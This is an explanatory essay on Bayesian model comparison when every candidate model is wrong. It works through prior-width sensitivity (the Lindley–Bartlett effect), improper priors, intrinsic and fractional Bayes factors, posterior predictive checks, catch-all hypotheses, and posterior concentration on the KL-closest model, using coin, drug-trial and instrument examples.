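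Averaging does not help with possibilities missing from the list, so Walker wants investigators to put their whole uncertainty into one prior. This is easy for repeated rolls of a die, because six probabilities that sum to one describe any die and a prior can cover all their possible values. Lifetimes can take infinitely many values, so they need a nonparametric prior, which ranges over whole distributions instead of a few parameters. A common choice is the Dirichlet process, which treats the intervals in any division of the time line like the faces of a die.

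This is the right answer to the charge of incoherence, but it is incomplete. The wide candidate covers every possible bias, which for a two-sided coin means every distribution for a single toss. It still fitted the 60 heads followed by 40 tails very badly, because it leaves out most of the ways in which tosses can depend on one another. Freedman's results also show that very wide priors can fail to converge when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. An investigator who wants to know which of two theories does better gets no direct answer from a prior that absorbs both.

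### The probability of being the best approximation

Walker's charge came up in the discussion under *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, a LessWrong essay. One commenter argued that spreading probability over several models of a die is coherent because the probabilities describe uncertainty about which model best approximates the die. The essay's author answered that this is fine if the investigator then averages over the models, but that reporting only the winning model's results understates the uncertainty.

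The commenter's reading has the advantage that a false candidate can still be the best approximation on the list. But Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data given that the candidate is the best approximation, and Vassend points out that this claim doesn't determine one. "The bias is 0.6" implies a probability for every sequence of tosses, but "0.6 is the best value on the list" doesn't, because it is compatible with many different true distributions. Vassend finds the same mismatch, which Walker was aware of, in Walker's own 2013 proposal for false models. The proposal puts a prior on the best-approximating parameter value but computes the likelihood as if that value were true.

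The mismatch can be large. Suppose the two candidates are independent tosses with a bias of 0.5 and independent tosses with a bias of 0.6. The real coin is sticky, and the investigator knows that it is one of two kinds:

- One kind is the coin from Dawid's example, which repeats its last result 80 percent of the time. For this coin, 0.5 is the better approximation.
- The other kind lands heads 84 percent of the time after a head and 24 percent of the time after a tail. In the long run 60 percent of its tosses are heads, so 0.6 is the better approximation.

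The investigator then learns that 60 of 100 tosses were heads. The ordinary likelihoods favour 0.6 by 7.5 to 1. But stickiness raises the standard deviation of the number of heads from about 5 to about 10, so 60 heads is only about 1.7 times as probable for the second kind of coin as for the first. With equal starting odds, the probability that 0.6 is the better approximation is about 63 percent, whereas the standard formula gives 88 percent.

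Vassend's own proposal keeps the hypotheses but reinterprets their probabilities. On this "verisimilitude" interpretation, a hypothesis's probability is the probability that it is the closest to the truth among those listed, and Vassend revises the axioms to match. The result depends on how the investigator measures closeness, which depends on the investigator's goals. Suppose an engineer approximates the storm curve with a straight line and knows that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure. If the building must survive the worst storm, the largest error matters, and the engineer can rule out certain steep lines in advance. If only the smallest error mattered, any line that crosses the true curve would be perfect, and steep lines should get more prior probability because they are more likely to cross it.

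Another philosopher, Jan Sprenger, interprets the probability counterfactually, as the probability that a candidate would be true if one of the candidates were. Vassend evaluates this counterfactual at the possible world most similar to the actual one, and argues that each of the two interpretations can then be translated into the other. A ranking of worlds by similarity to the actual one yields a ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth, and vice versa.

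Reinterpreting the probability does not by itself justify the ordinary likelihoods. If the supposition means taking the list for granted, 88 percent is correct, but it describes an imaginary coin with independent tosses. If it means asking which candidate would be true in the world most similar to ours where one of them is true, the answer depends on the real, sticky coin and is 63 percent again. Investigators who want the probability that a candidate is the best approximation must therefore model how the truth might depart from their candidates, which they cannot fully do in the M-open case.

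Even a correct probability that a model is closest to the truth only compares it with the other candidates, so a model could have a 99 percent probability of being the best on the list and still predict badly. Vassend (2016), in *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth*, argues that Bayesianism can accommodate one hypothesis being closer to the truth than another, but is hard to reconcile with approximate truth in an absolute sense.

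### Checking a model without a rival

Gelman and Shalizi avoid the problem by not assigning probabilities to models. They say that most statisticians' prior belief that some parameter value makes their model true is 0, although the formulas set it to 1. They treat the prior as a testable assumption that also makes estimates more stable. The statistician fits a model, looks for ways it fails, and revises it.

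Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The statistician draws a parameter value from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The simulated data sets, written y_rep, follow the model's predictive distribution given the real data y. The statistician then chooses some feature T of the data and compares its real value with its simulated values. Gelman and Shalizi prefer to do this with graphs, but a number can summarise it:

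Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y)

A very small value means the model would rarely produce data this extreme in that respect. If low values of T are suspicious instead, the inequality is reversed.

For the coin that gave 60 heads followed by 40 tails, let T be the number of times the result changes from one toss to the next. The real sequence has one change. Sequences simulated from the fitted wide candidate average about 47 changes and rarely have fewer than 35, and the probability of one change or none is below one in a trillion. The narrow candidate does no better. If T had been the total number of heads, the check would not have revealed the misfit, because both candidates typically produce about 60 heads.

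This check measures absolute fit, because it compares the data with one model's predictions and needs no alternative model. A Bayes factor measures only relative fit, so it can strongly favour one of two candidates even when both fit badly. That is why the posterior model probabilities stayed at 70, 16 and 14 percent when the heads all came first. Gelman and Shalizi compare this with physics around 1900, when the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies showed that Newtonian theory had problems before anyone had a replacement.

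In their research on American elections, Gelman and colleagues first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect vary by state, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When they repeated the analysis after the 2008 election, the improved model also failed, and they expanded it again. They never computed the probability that any of these models was true. *Bayesian inference is not what you think it is!*, a 2025 post on Gelman's blog, restates the position that Bayesian methods are a way to do better inference within a model, and that a model should not be rejected just because it is false.

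Passing a check may mean little, because the model has already been fitted to the data used to test it. Statisticians disagree about whether this leaves such checks with too little power to detect errors. Failing a check isn't necessarily serious either, since with enough data every model fails somewhere. The useful information is how a model fails and whether that affects the conclusions. Checking also doesn't rank models that pass, or that fail in different ways. The problem of interpreting probabilities also remains within each model, because the posterior for θ is a distribution over values that are all, strictly speaking, false. Gelman and Shalizi can accept this because they don't claim that the prior represents belief.

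### Reserving probability for an unknown model

Another option is to keep the posterior model probabilities but admit that the list may be incomplete. Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008), in *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison*, add an unknown model X to the list and give it a prior probability. They define doubt as its posterior probability:

D = p(d | X) × p(X) / [p(d | X) × p(X) + Σᵢ p(d | Mᵢ) × p(Mᵢ)]

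Here d is the data and the Mᵢ are the known candidates. If p(X) is one in a thousand and the data are a million times as probable under X as under the only known candidate, doubt rises to 99.9 percent.

The hard part is finding p(d | X) for a model that nobody has written down. One could use the highest possible value by imagining a model that predicts exactly the data that occurred. But there are 2ᴺ such models for N coin tosses, so each would deserve a tiny prior probability. Starkman and colleagues instead estimate how well a good model should fit:

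ln p(d | X) = −χ²/2 − (k/2) × ln n

where n is the number of observations and k is the assumed number of parameters in X. For normally distributed noise of known size, the squared errors of a correct model, each divided by the noise variance, add up to about n − k. The authors set χ² somewhat higher than this, so that bad luck alone seldom creates doubt about a correct model. The last term is a standard penalty for fitting k parameters.

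They tested the method on simulated data from a line through the origin with slope 0.1. When they fitted the correct model to 100 points, doubt wrongly increased in about 14 percent of the simulations, and raising χ² could reduce this to 5 percent. They then treated a constant as the only known model. With at least five data points, doubt rose in all 1,000 simulations from a prior of one in 100,000 to practically 1.

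The method depends heavily on knowing the size of the noise. If the investigator estimates it from the same data, a bad model's errors can be mistaken for larger noise. The sum of squared errors also ignores their order, so errors that are all positive in the first half of the data and all negative in the second can look harmless. Doubt suits an investigator who thinks the list might be incomplete. An investigator who is certain it is incomplete must set p(X) to 1, which makes D equal to 1 whatever the data are. Gelman and Shalizi object more generally to adding "none of the above" to the list, because it can change the posterior substantially even if someone could calculate its likelihood.

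### New hypotheses and old evidence

An investigator's doubts may lead her to suspect that a model is missing, but she still needs to know what to do when someone thinks of one. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) illustrates the problem with a food inspector. She assumes that 1 percent of dishes are infected with salmonella in a restaurant that takes precautions, and 20 percent in one that does not. She tests five dishes from a restaurant and all five are positive. The data favour the hypothesis that the restaurant takes no precautions by 3.2 million to 1, but the result makes her wonder whether her test strips are contaminated and would come out positive on anything.

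Standard Bayesian updating cannot take this thought into account, because the hypothesis was not on her original list. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a catch-all hypothesis, which contains every hypothesis that nobody has formulated yet. When someone formulates one of these, the investigator takes its prior probability from the catch-all and leaves the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities unchanged. Suppose the inspector decides that contamination should have had a prior probability of 1 percent, and splits the rest equally between the two kinds of restaurant. Five positives have a probability of 1 if the strips are contaminated and 0.00032 if the restaurant is careless, so the posterior probability of contamination is about 98 percent, which seems sensible.

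Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) found in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that an open-minded Bayesian can lose the standard guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis's forecasts if new hypotheses keep arriving, even after someone has proposed the true one.

In one version of the proposal, the investigator may give a new hypothesis any posterior probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and the true hypothesis is on the list. If the investigator keeps adding false hypotheses that predict tails with certainty, and initially gives each one somewhat more than 10 percent, the forecast probability of heads never settles at 90 percent.

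Limiting the total prior probability of new hypotheses does not solve this. Suppose the coin is fair, the true hypothesis is on the list, and the catch-all has a prior probability of one half. The first new hypothesis gets half of the catch-all's probability, the second gets a quarter, and so on. Each new hypothesis fits all the past tosses perfectly, because its inventor has seen them, and then makes a biased forecast of the next one. Every toss halves the probability that the fair-coin hypothesis gives to the sequence, while the next new hypothesis will still fit the whole sequence perfectly. If the older hypotheses all forecast 0.5 in the meantime, a wait of just over 12 tosses is enough to give the tenth new hypothesis most of the posterior probability, despite its tiny prior. Later ones need only slightly longer waits, so the forecasts keep going wrong.

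Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair gives new hypotheses no credit for old data. They set a new hypothesis's likelihood on past outcomes equal to the probability that the investigator's own forecasts gave those outcomes, so its posterior probability when it is added equals its prior. Because the prior probability reserved for new hypotheses is limited, adding them can lower the true hypothesis's probability only by a bounded amount in total, and the next-toss forecasts converge on the true ones with probability one.

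Under this rule, the food inspector would start the hypothesis that the strips are contaminated at 1 percent, despite the five positive results, and would need three more positives to bring it above 50 percent. This low starting probability protects against an endless supply of hypotheses tailored to the data, but the theorem's guarantee holds only if someone eventually proposes the true hypothesis.

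### Choosing a prior after seeing the data

The usual objection to giving a new hypothesis credit for old data is that this counts the data twice, once to suggest the hypothesis and once to confirm it. For example, after seeing the coin land heads 60 times in 100 tosses, an investigator could add a candidate whose bias is exactly 0.6, which would beat the fair candidate by 7.5 to 1. But a candidate whose bias is always set to the observed frequency can never do worse than the fair candidate, even when the coin is fair, so the comparison can no longer produce evidence of fairness.

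The blogger Dynomight nevertheless defends the practice, with good reason, in an essay called "Good if make prior after data instead of before". Nobody can list every possible hypothesis in advance, and data often reveal a distinction the investigator had overlooked. An investigator who refuses to revise the list keeps a prior they no longer consider reasonable.

The new prior should also cover the other hypotheses that different data would have suggested. The prior of the change-point candidate for the 60 heads and 40 tails does this in part, because it covers every possible change point rather than favoring a change after toss 60. But the investigator got the idea of a change from the data, and might have thought of a trend or a cycle if the tosses had looked different. Even if there were a million other kinds of pattern, all equally plausible beforehand, dividing the prior by a million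 would reduce the advantage over the narrow candidate only from about 10²⁴ to 10¹⁸. The same correction would more than cancel a Bayes factor of 10.

In most comparisons, the margin is closer to 10 than to 10²⁴, and investigators are poor judges of what they would have believed before seeing the data. New data make that judgement less important. If the next ten tosses were all tails, those tosses alone would favour the change-point candidate over the fair one by about 800 to 1, and over the wide and narrow candidates by about 4,000 to 1 or more.

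## How the width of a prior can decide a comparison

A coin's bias has to lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much a candidate can lose by spreading its prior widely. Many other quantities, such as the average effect of a drug, could in principle be any number, so an investigator can make the prior arbitrarily wide. For any given data set, a wide enough prior will reverse which candidate the Bayes factor favors.

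### The Lindley–Bartlett effect

Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and their blood pressure falls by 2.5 mmHg on average. The standard deviation of the change is known to be 10 mmHg. In units of 10 mmHg, each patient's fall is a draw from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and the observed mean is 0.25. The usual test statistic, z, is the observed mean times √n, or 2.5, which gives p = 0.012 in a conventional significance test.

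The null candidate fixes μ at exactly 0. The alternative gives μ a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation t. The scatter of the patients around their average is equally probable under both, so only the average matters. Under the null it has variance 1/n. Under the alternative, the uncertainty about μ raises this to t² + 1/n. Dividing the first density by the second gives the Bayes factor for the null:

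BF = √(1 + nt²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nt²/(1 + nt²))

Once nt² is large, the exponential hardly changes, but the square root keeps growing in proportion to t.

| Prior standard deviation | Prior chance of an effect above 10 mmHg, up or down | Estimated effect under the alternative | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 1 (10 mmHg) | 32% | 2.48 ± 1.00 mmHg | 2.2 to 1 for the alternative |
| t = 10 (100 mmHg) | 92% | 2.50 ± 1.00 mmHg | 4.4 to 1 for the null |
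| t = 100 (1,000 mmHg) | 99% | 2.50 ± 1.00 mmHg | 44 to 1 for the null |

If there is an effect, the data determine its size almost regardless of the prior, but the investigator's choice of t decides the comparison. That choice also changes the expected fall in blood pressure. If the two candidates start with equal probability and the investigator averages over both, the expected fall is 1.7 mmHg with t = 1 and 0.06 mmHg with t = 100.

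Miodrag Lovric shows in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* that whenever z is above 1 or below −1, there is exactly one width, which he calls the flip point, where the comparison switches from favouring the alternative to favouring the null. Here it is t = 2.26, or about 23 mmHg. Stronger data only move the flip point further out, to t = 9 for z = 3. The width most favourable to the alternative is t = 0.23, where the data favour it by only 5.5 to 1.

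The effect is named after Dennis Lindley, who published it as a paradox in 1957, and M. S. Bartlett, whose comment the same year supplied what *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls a crucial correction. Jeffreys had described it in 1939. Lindley held the prior and z fixed while the sample grew. With t = 1, z = 1.96 and 16,818 observations, a frequentist is 95 percent confident that μ isn't zero, while a Bayesian who started with even odds is 95 percent sure that μ is zero.

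Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, objects that z does not stay the same as data accumulate. If the drug works, z keeps growing, and the Bayes factor eventually favours the alternative. In the example, if the average fall remained 2.5 mmHg, the Bayes factor under t = 100 would drop from 44 to 1 for the null to 2.7 to 1 after 200 patients, and would be 6.8 to 1 for the alternative after 300. More data can therefore overcome any fixed width, but the effect of a wider prior does not shrink. The Bayes factors for t = 10 and t = 100 still differ by a factor of ten after 300 patients, and at this effect size each tenfold widening takes about 74 more patients to offset.

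Yao (2021), in *Marginal liklihood and the Lindley paradox*, notes that the paradox can survive when the null is a narrow spike instead of a single point. A spike is more realistic, since hardly any drug has an effect of exactly zero. Giving the null a standard deviation of 0.1 mmHg changes the 44 to 1 into 45 to 1.

### Why improper priors leave the ratio undefined

An investigator who wants to be neutral may go further and give μ the same prior density, c, at every value from minus infinity to infinity. This density integrates to infinity, so it is not a probability distribution, and statisticians call such a prior improper. It causes no problem in estimation, because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels, leaving an estimate of 2.5 ± 1 mmHg.

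In the Bayes factor, c multiplies the alternative's marginal likelihood and nothing cancels it. The Bayes factor for the alternative is

c × √(2π/n) × exp(z²/2) = 5.7 × c

A flat prior with a density of 1 per centimetre of mercury gives 5.7 to 1 for the alternative, and one with a density of 1 per millimetre gives 57 to 1. No belief about the drug distinguishes the two priors. Simpson, writing on Gelman's blog about a paper co-written with Gelman and Michael Betancourt, explains the problem in terms of forecasts. To forecast data from a candidate, one first draws a parameter value from its prior. This is impossible with an improper prior, so there is no forecast to score.

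Berger and Pericchi (2001), in *Objective Bayesian Methods for Model Selection*, nevertheless consider the answer with c = 1 reasonable in this test, and better than any answer from an arbitrary wide prior. The reason seems to be the units. When the standard deviation of one observation is 1, a flat density of 1 is as high as the peak of a normal prior with t = 0.4, a sensible width for this drug.

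The constants do cancel if both candidates contain the same parameter and give it the same improper prior. If the variability between patients were unknown, for instance, it would appear in both. Jeffreys relied on this cancellation. But it is hard to decide when a parameter is the same. Berger and Pericchi give the example of predicting a car's fuel consumption from its weight, or from its weight and engine size. The coefficient for weight appears in both formulas but is larger in the first, because heavy cars tend to have large engines and the coefficient then includes some of the effect of engine size.

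### Accepting the penalty

Defenders of the Bayes factor often reply that the prior is part of the model, so a model with a bad prior should lose. *Prior sensitivity in theory testing* makes this case for psychology, where parameters often correspond to variables that researchers have a theory about, and the prior can express that theory.

This is correct under the definition of a candidate used here. A prior with t = 100 implies that the drug will probably raise or lower blood pressure by more than 670 mmHg, which the data refute. Robert adds that as t grows, the prior probability of any range of effects compatible with the data shrinks towards zero, so preferring the null is coherent. According to *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), the result looks paradoxical only to people who believe that a diffuse prior represents a lack of knowledge.

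But many investigators choose a wide prior for that reason, and then read 44 to 1 as evidence that the drug does nothing. The data are evidence against the combined claim that the drug works and that its effect is probably enormous, but a doctor who asks whether the drug works is asking only about the first part of that claim.

### Eliciting one prior or reporting several

If the prior matters this much, the investigator could choose it more carefully. This works well for the blood-pressure drug. Any cardiologist would rule out widths of t = 10 and t = 100, and every width from 0.2 to 1 favours the alternative, by between 2.2 to 1 and 5.5 to 1.

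Relying on an expert to set the prior's width works less well when the effect is small and the sample is large. Lovric considers a trial with 5,000 patients and z = 1.96, where the observed effect is 0.028 standard deviations. A prior with a width of 0.05 standard deviations favours the alternative by 1.6 to 1, and one with a width of 1 favours the null by 10 to 1. An expert would have to say in advance whether effects of this kind are typically a twentieth of a standard deviation or a whole one.

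Experts can also disagree about which prior is reasonable. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments, with over 1,000 participants, that seemed to show future events influencing people's present responses. In *Why psychologists must change the way they analyze their data* (2011), Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the experiments with a default prior and found the evidence "weak to nonexistent". In *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, Bem, Utts and Johnson called that prior unrealistic and reported strong evidence from the same data using a prior they considered more reasonable.

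Few users turn their prior knowledge into a prior. *Why Bayesian Psychologists Should Change the Way They Use the Bayes Factor* criticises psychologists for this, and for not choosing default priors that give well-calibrated results either. Berger and Pericchi think that careful elicitation for every parameter of every model is "essentially impossible" when there are many models, and a waste of the experts' time. Users usually rely on the software's default prior instead. *Prior Sensitivity of Null Hypothesis Bayesian Testing* finds that the recommended default scales of four Bayes factors usually bias the result for or against the null. For z = 2 and 50 observations, Lovric finds that the default prior in the popular program JASP gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1, so a slightly different default would have changed which hypothesis the data favoured.

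A more modest proposal is to report the result for several priors. Etz, in *Understanding Bayes*, advises choosing the most reasonable prior and then checking how much the conclusion depends on it. In an example from *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, a sceptic's null hypothesis beats the priors of three proponents by 7.1, 5.0 and 26.2 to 1, so the null wins whichever proponent's prior is used. Dividing one of these numbers by another compares two proponents' priors, and the most successful beats the least successful by about 5 to 1.

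When the range includes some widths that favour one candidate and some that favour the other, the report should say that the data do not decide between them. I expect this to be common for results near the usual significance threshold. But someone still has to choose where the range ends. For the drug, no normal prior centred on zero favours the alternative by more than 5.5 to 1, while support for the null grows without limit as the prior widens.

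### Spending some of the data on the prior

The remaining reply takes the choice of width away from the investigator. The intrinsic Bayes factor, which Berger and Pericchi introduced in 1996, starts with an improper prior and uses a few observations to turn it into a proper one. It then compares the candidates on the rest of the data. Berger (2012), in *Lecture 6*, works through the case of a normal mean, where one observation is enough. If that observation is x, the flat prior becomes a normal distribution with mean x and variance 1, the constant c cancels, and the Bayes factor for the alternative is

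exp(z²/2)/√n × exp(−x²/2) = 2.3 × exp(−x²/2)

The answer now depends on which patient supplies x. A patient whose blood pressure did not change gives 2.3 to 1 for the alternative. A patient whose blood pressure changed by 20 mmHg gives 3.2 to 1 for the null, because the resulting prior is centred far from the other patients' average. *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* (2026) proposes finding the extreme value over every training sample that could have occurred, which here would be 2.3 to 1 for the alternative.

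The more common solution is to average over all the patients, but the result depends on the type of average. If the patients' changes vary as the model predicts, the arithmetic mean gives about 1.6 to 1 for the alternative, the median 1.8 and the geometric mean 1.3. With three or more candidates, the results can also contradict one another, because the factor for A over B times the factor for B over C need not equal the factor for A over C. Robert (2022), in *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses*, concludes that this procedure is not properly Bayesian, and adds that in some problems the data cannot be split as required.

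Anthony O'Hagan's fractional Bayes factor, from 1995, forms the prior by raising the whole likelihood to a small power b, which avoids choosing particular observations. It uses the remaining power, 1 − b, for the comparison. In the drug example the factor for the alternative is √b × exp((1 − b)z²/2). The common choice for b is the smallest number of observations that makes the prior proper, divided by n. Here that is 1/100, which gives 2.2 to 1, while b = 1/10 gives 5.3 to 1. *The Lindley paradox* (2016) quotes O'Hagan's worry that he might seem only to have replaced one arbitrary choice with another. Berger warns that the method fails when the range of possible data depends on the parameter.

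Berger and Pericchi's best defence of the arithmetic version is that, in large samples, it behaves like an ordinary Bayes factor with a sensible prior, which they call the intrinsic prior. For the normal mean, Berger's method gives a normal prior with t = √2, or 14 mmHg, and the ordinary Bayes factor with that prior is again 1.6 to 1. The fractional version with b = 1/100 gives nearly the same Bayes factor as a normal prior with t = 1.

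This answers the charge that the method has no Bayesian meaning, but it also shows that the method sets the width of the prior. That width is based on the variability between patients, without regard to how large drug effects usually are. It happens to be reasonable for the drug, but in Lovric's trial of 5,000 patients, the same t = √2 would favour the null by 15 to 1, although an investigator who expected small effects would have found slight evidence for the alternative.

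### Gelman's objection and the coherence defence

Gelman (2017) wrote on his blog, "I generally hate Bayes factors myself". His technical reason is the one in the table above. He often works with strong data and deliberately weak priors, which are good enough for estimating a parameter because the data soon outweigh them. But the marginal likelihood can depend heavily on features of those priors that barely affect the estimates. A weak prior may work well for estimating the effect in this trial and still be a terrible forecast of the effect in a new one, and the marginal likelihood scores the prior as a forecast. Simpson therefore recommends comparing models by their predictions after fitting them to data. Gelman would also rather expand a model than choose between models, as he did in his election research.

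A reader of Gelman's post asked him what he would use instead to convey the weight of evidence. Someone else replied that wanting such a statistic does not mean a good one exists. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder think one does, and defend the Bayes factor as a meaningful measure of evidence.

Wagenmakers argues in *Bayes Factors for Those who Hate Bayes Factors, Part II* that sensitivity to the prior is necessary for coherence. His example compares a treatment with a sham treatment in ten pairs of patients. Under the null, each is equally likely to do better, while the alternative has a uniform prior on the treatment's chance of doing better. The treatment does better in the first five pairs and the sham in the last five. Taken together, the ten results favour the null by 2.7 to 1.

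The first five alone favour the alternative by 5.3 to 1. The last five would also favour it by 5.3 to 1 if the investigator analysed them with a fresh uniform prior, but the two results combined would then contradict the original 2.7 to 1 in favour of the null. The coherent analysis starts the second batch from the posterior after the first, which makes more successes very probable. Five failures are then so improbable under the alternative that they favour the null by 14.4 to 1, and dividing 14.4 by 5.3 gives the 2.7 for all the data together.

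The argument is sound and shows that a coherent comparison must depend on the prior, but it doesn't help the investigator choose the initial prior. For both t = 1 and t = 100, the result is the same whether the 100 patients arrive together or in batches, yet it favours the drug when t = 1 and the null when t = 100.

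## What Bayesian comparison does when every candidate is wrong

Enough data will outweigh a badly chosen prior width, but it won't correct a wrong likelihood. When every candidate is misspecified, the posterior model probabilities still add up to one, and in a large sample nearly all of the probability usually goes to a single false candidate, determined by the law of large numbers.

### The closest candidate wins in the long run

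Suppose the observations are independent draws from the true distribution p, and two candidates q₁ and q₂ have no free parameters. The log Bayes factor for q₁ is then a sum with one term per observation, so its average tends to the expected value of a single term:

(1/n) × ln BF → E_p[ln(q₁(y)/q₂(y))]

Inserting p(y) into both halves of the ratio turns the right-hand side into a difference of KL divergences:

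E_p[ln(p(y)/q₂(y))] − E_p[ln(p(y)/q₁(y))] = KL(p, q₂) − KL(p, q₁)

If q₁ is closer to the truth, this difference is positive, the Bayes factor grows exponentially, and the posterior probability of q₁ tends to one.

Free parameters do not change the limit. A candidate's marginal likelihood is its maximum likelihood times the Occam factor, which for a candidate with d parameters normally shrinks like n^(−d/2). The logarithm of that factor grows in magnitude only like ln n, so it tends to zero when divided by n. In the limit, each candidate is therefore compared at its parameter value closest to the truth.

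*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) gives the example of a fair coin and two candidate models that fix the probability of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. Their KL divergences from the truth are 0.0130 and 0.0204 nats per toss, so the log Bayes factor in favor of 0.42 grows by 0.0074 nats per toss on average. At that rate, the odds for 0.42 reach about 1,700 to 1 after 1,000 tosses.

The result goes back to Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Kleijn and van der Vaart's *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) extended the theory to models with infinitely many parameters, where the posterior concentrates near the closest distributions that the prior allows. Concentration in these models requires extra conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin's *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013)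 shows by example that giving positive prior probability to every neighbourhood of the closest distribution is not always enough.

The limit is useful to an investigator who wants good forecasts, even one who doesn't believe that any of the candidates is true. The candidate with the smallest KL divergence also has the lowest expected log loss on the next observation, so with enough data the posterior concentrates on the candidate that forecasts best by that measure.

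### What closeness leaves out

The candidate closest in KL divergence may be a poor choice for other purposes, because log loss is very sensitive to rare observations. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, points out that the loss grows without limit as the probability a candidate gives to an outcome approaches zero. A few outliers can therefore outweigh the rest of the data.

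Suppose an instrument's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, except that a fault produces an error of 100 in one reading out of a hundred. Two candidate models are both normal with variance 1, but the first has mean 0 and the second has mean 1. The first describes 99 percent of the readings exactly. An ordinary reading favours it by 0.5 nats on average, but a faulty one favours the second by 99.5. The second therefore gains an average of 0.5 nats per reading, and its posterior probability approaches 1 as readings accumulate. Its mean is correct for someone who wants the average error over all readings, including the faulty ones, but wrong for someone who wants the instrument's usual error.

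The posterior within a candidate also gives the wrong amount of uncertainty about the parameters. A 95 percent credible interval is a range that contains 95 percent of the posterior probability. If the likelihood is right, such intervals contain the true parameter value in about 95 percent of large samples. If it is wrong, they can miss even the closest value much more often. In the earlier drug trial, the candidates assumed that patients' changes in blood pressure had a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. If the real figure were 20, a 95 percent interval for the average change would contain the correct value only 67 percent of the time, however many patients took part.

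One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power w below one before applying Bayes' rule. In this example w = 1/4 would restore the coverage exactly, but in a model with several parameters a single power generally won't correct all the intervals. Other methods replace log loss with a loss less sensitive to outliers, which changes the parameter value the posterior converges to.

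Economists call the best-fitting parameter value of a wrong model its pseudo-true value. In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) ask when a Bayesian should base decisions on it. Suppose a health service wants to know a drug's average effect on blood pressure nationwide, and uses a model in which the effect is the same in every clinic. At five clinics, blood pressure fell by an average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 mmHg, and each clinic treated so many patients that these averages contain no sampling error. The effects differ between clinics, so the model is wrong, and its pseudo-true value is 3 mmHg if the clinics count equally.

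A Bayesian in this position needs a prior on the model's errors, which here are the gaps between the clinics' results and the nationwide effect. Andrews and colleagues study priors under which only the overall size of the errors matters. They find that the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true value if the prior treats the errors as negligible and has thin tails, so that errors much larger than needed to explain the data are extremely improbable. But once the data show a misfit, giving even a tiny weight to a second prior that allows errors of any size prevents this concentration, and the investigator remains uncertain about the effect even with unlimited data.

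Andrews and colleagues also derive an interval that widens as the misfit grows and has the correct average coverage under every prior in their class. For the five clinics, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.0 to 5.0 mmHg. If the clinics' results had been equally spaced from 2.8 to 3.2 mmHg, the interval would have run from 2.8 to 3.2. Their theory measures fit by weighted squared errors, so it does not apply directly to KL divergence. But whenever a parameter value is only the best fit of a wrong model, an investigator needs some reason to think that the model's errors do not affect the quantity of interest.

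### A tie between two wrong coins

Berk's limit does not determine a winner when two candidates are equally close to the truth. Suppose a coin is fair, and the two candidates fix its bias at 0.2 and 0.8. Each has a KL divergence of 0.223 nats per toss, so neither is better. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by four, and every tail divides them by four. If the candidates start with equal probability, the posterior odds are

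4^(heads − tails)

The exponent, heads minus tails, is a random walk that moves one step up or down at each toss with equal probability. Its standard deviation after n tosses is √n, so it is typically about 10 steps from zero after 100 tosses and about 100 steps after 10,000. A fair coin often gives a split as uneven as 55 heads and 45 tails, but that sample favours 0.8 over 0.2 by about a million to one.

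A lead of four steps gives one candidate more than 99 percent of the posterior probability. The lead is at least this large in about 76 percent of samples of 100 tosses and about 98 percent of samples of 10,000. The average log Bayes factor per toss still tends to zero, but the posterior depends on the total. The random walk also returns to zero infinitely often, so an investigator who kept tossing would forever alternate between near certainty in one candidate and near certainty in the other.

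The false certainty also makes the forecasts worse. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the investigator gives the next head a probability of almost exactly 0.8. The expected log loss is 0.92 nats, compared with 0.69 for the forecast of 0.5 that the investigator would have made before seeing any data.

This would rarely happen if one of the candidates were true. If the data come from p, the expected value of the Bayes factor for a rival q is

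E_p[q(D)/p(D)] = Σ p(D) × q(D)/p(D) ≤ 1

The Bayes factor for a false candidate over the true one is never negative and averages at most 1, so the probability that it reaches k is at most 1/k. It therefore reaches 99 to 1 in at most about 1 percent of samples, whatever the sample size. When both candidates are false, this limit is not guaranteed.

Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause similar problems. In the example with biases of 0.42 and 0.6, the log Bayes factor after 1,000 tosses has a mean of 7.4 nats in favour of the better candidate and a standard deviation of 11.5. Yang and Zhu calculate that the worse candidate gets more than 99 percent of the posterior probability in 14.8 percent of such samples. The mean grows in proportion to the number of tosses and the standard deviation only in proportion to its square root, so the comparison eventually favours the better candidate. But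 the chance of support this strong for the worse candidate stays above 1 percent until the sample reaches about 11,600 tosses.

This happens only if the candidates err in opposite directions. If they set the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.42, a sample strongly favours 0.4 only when it contains far fewer heads than a fair coin normally produces, so the comparison readily favours 0.42.

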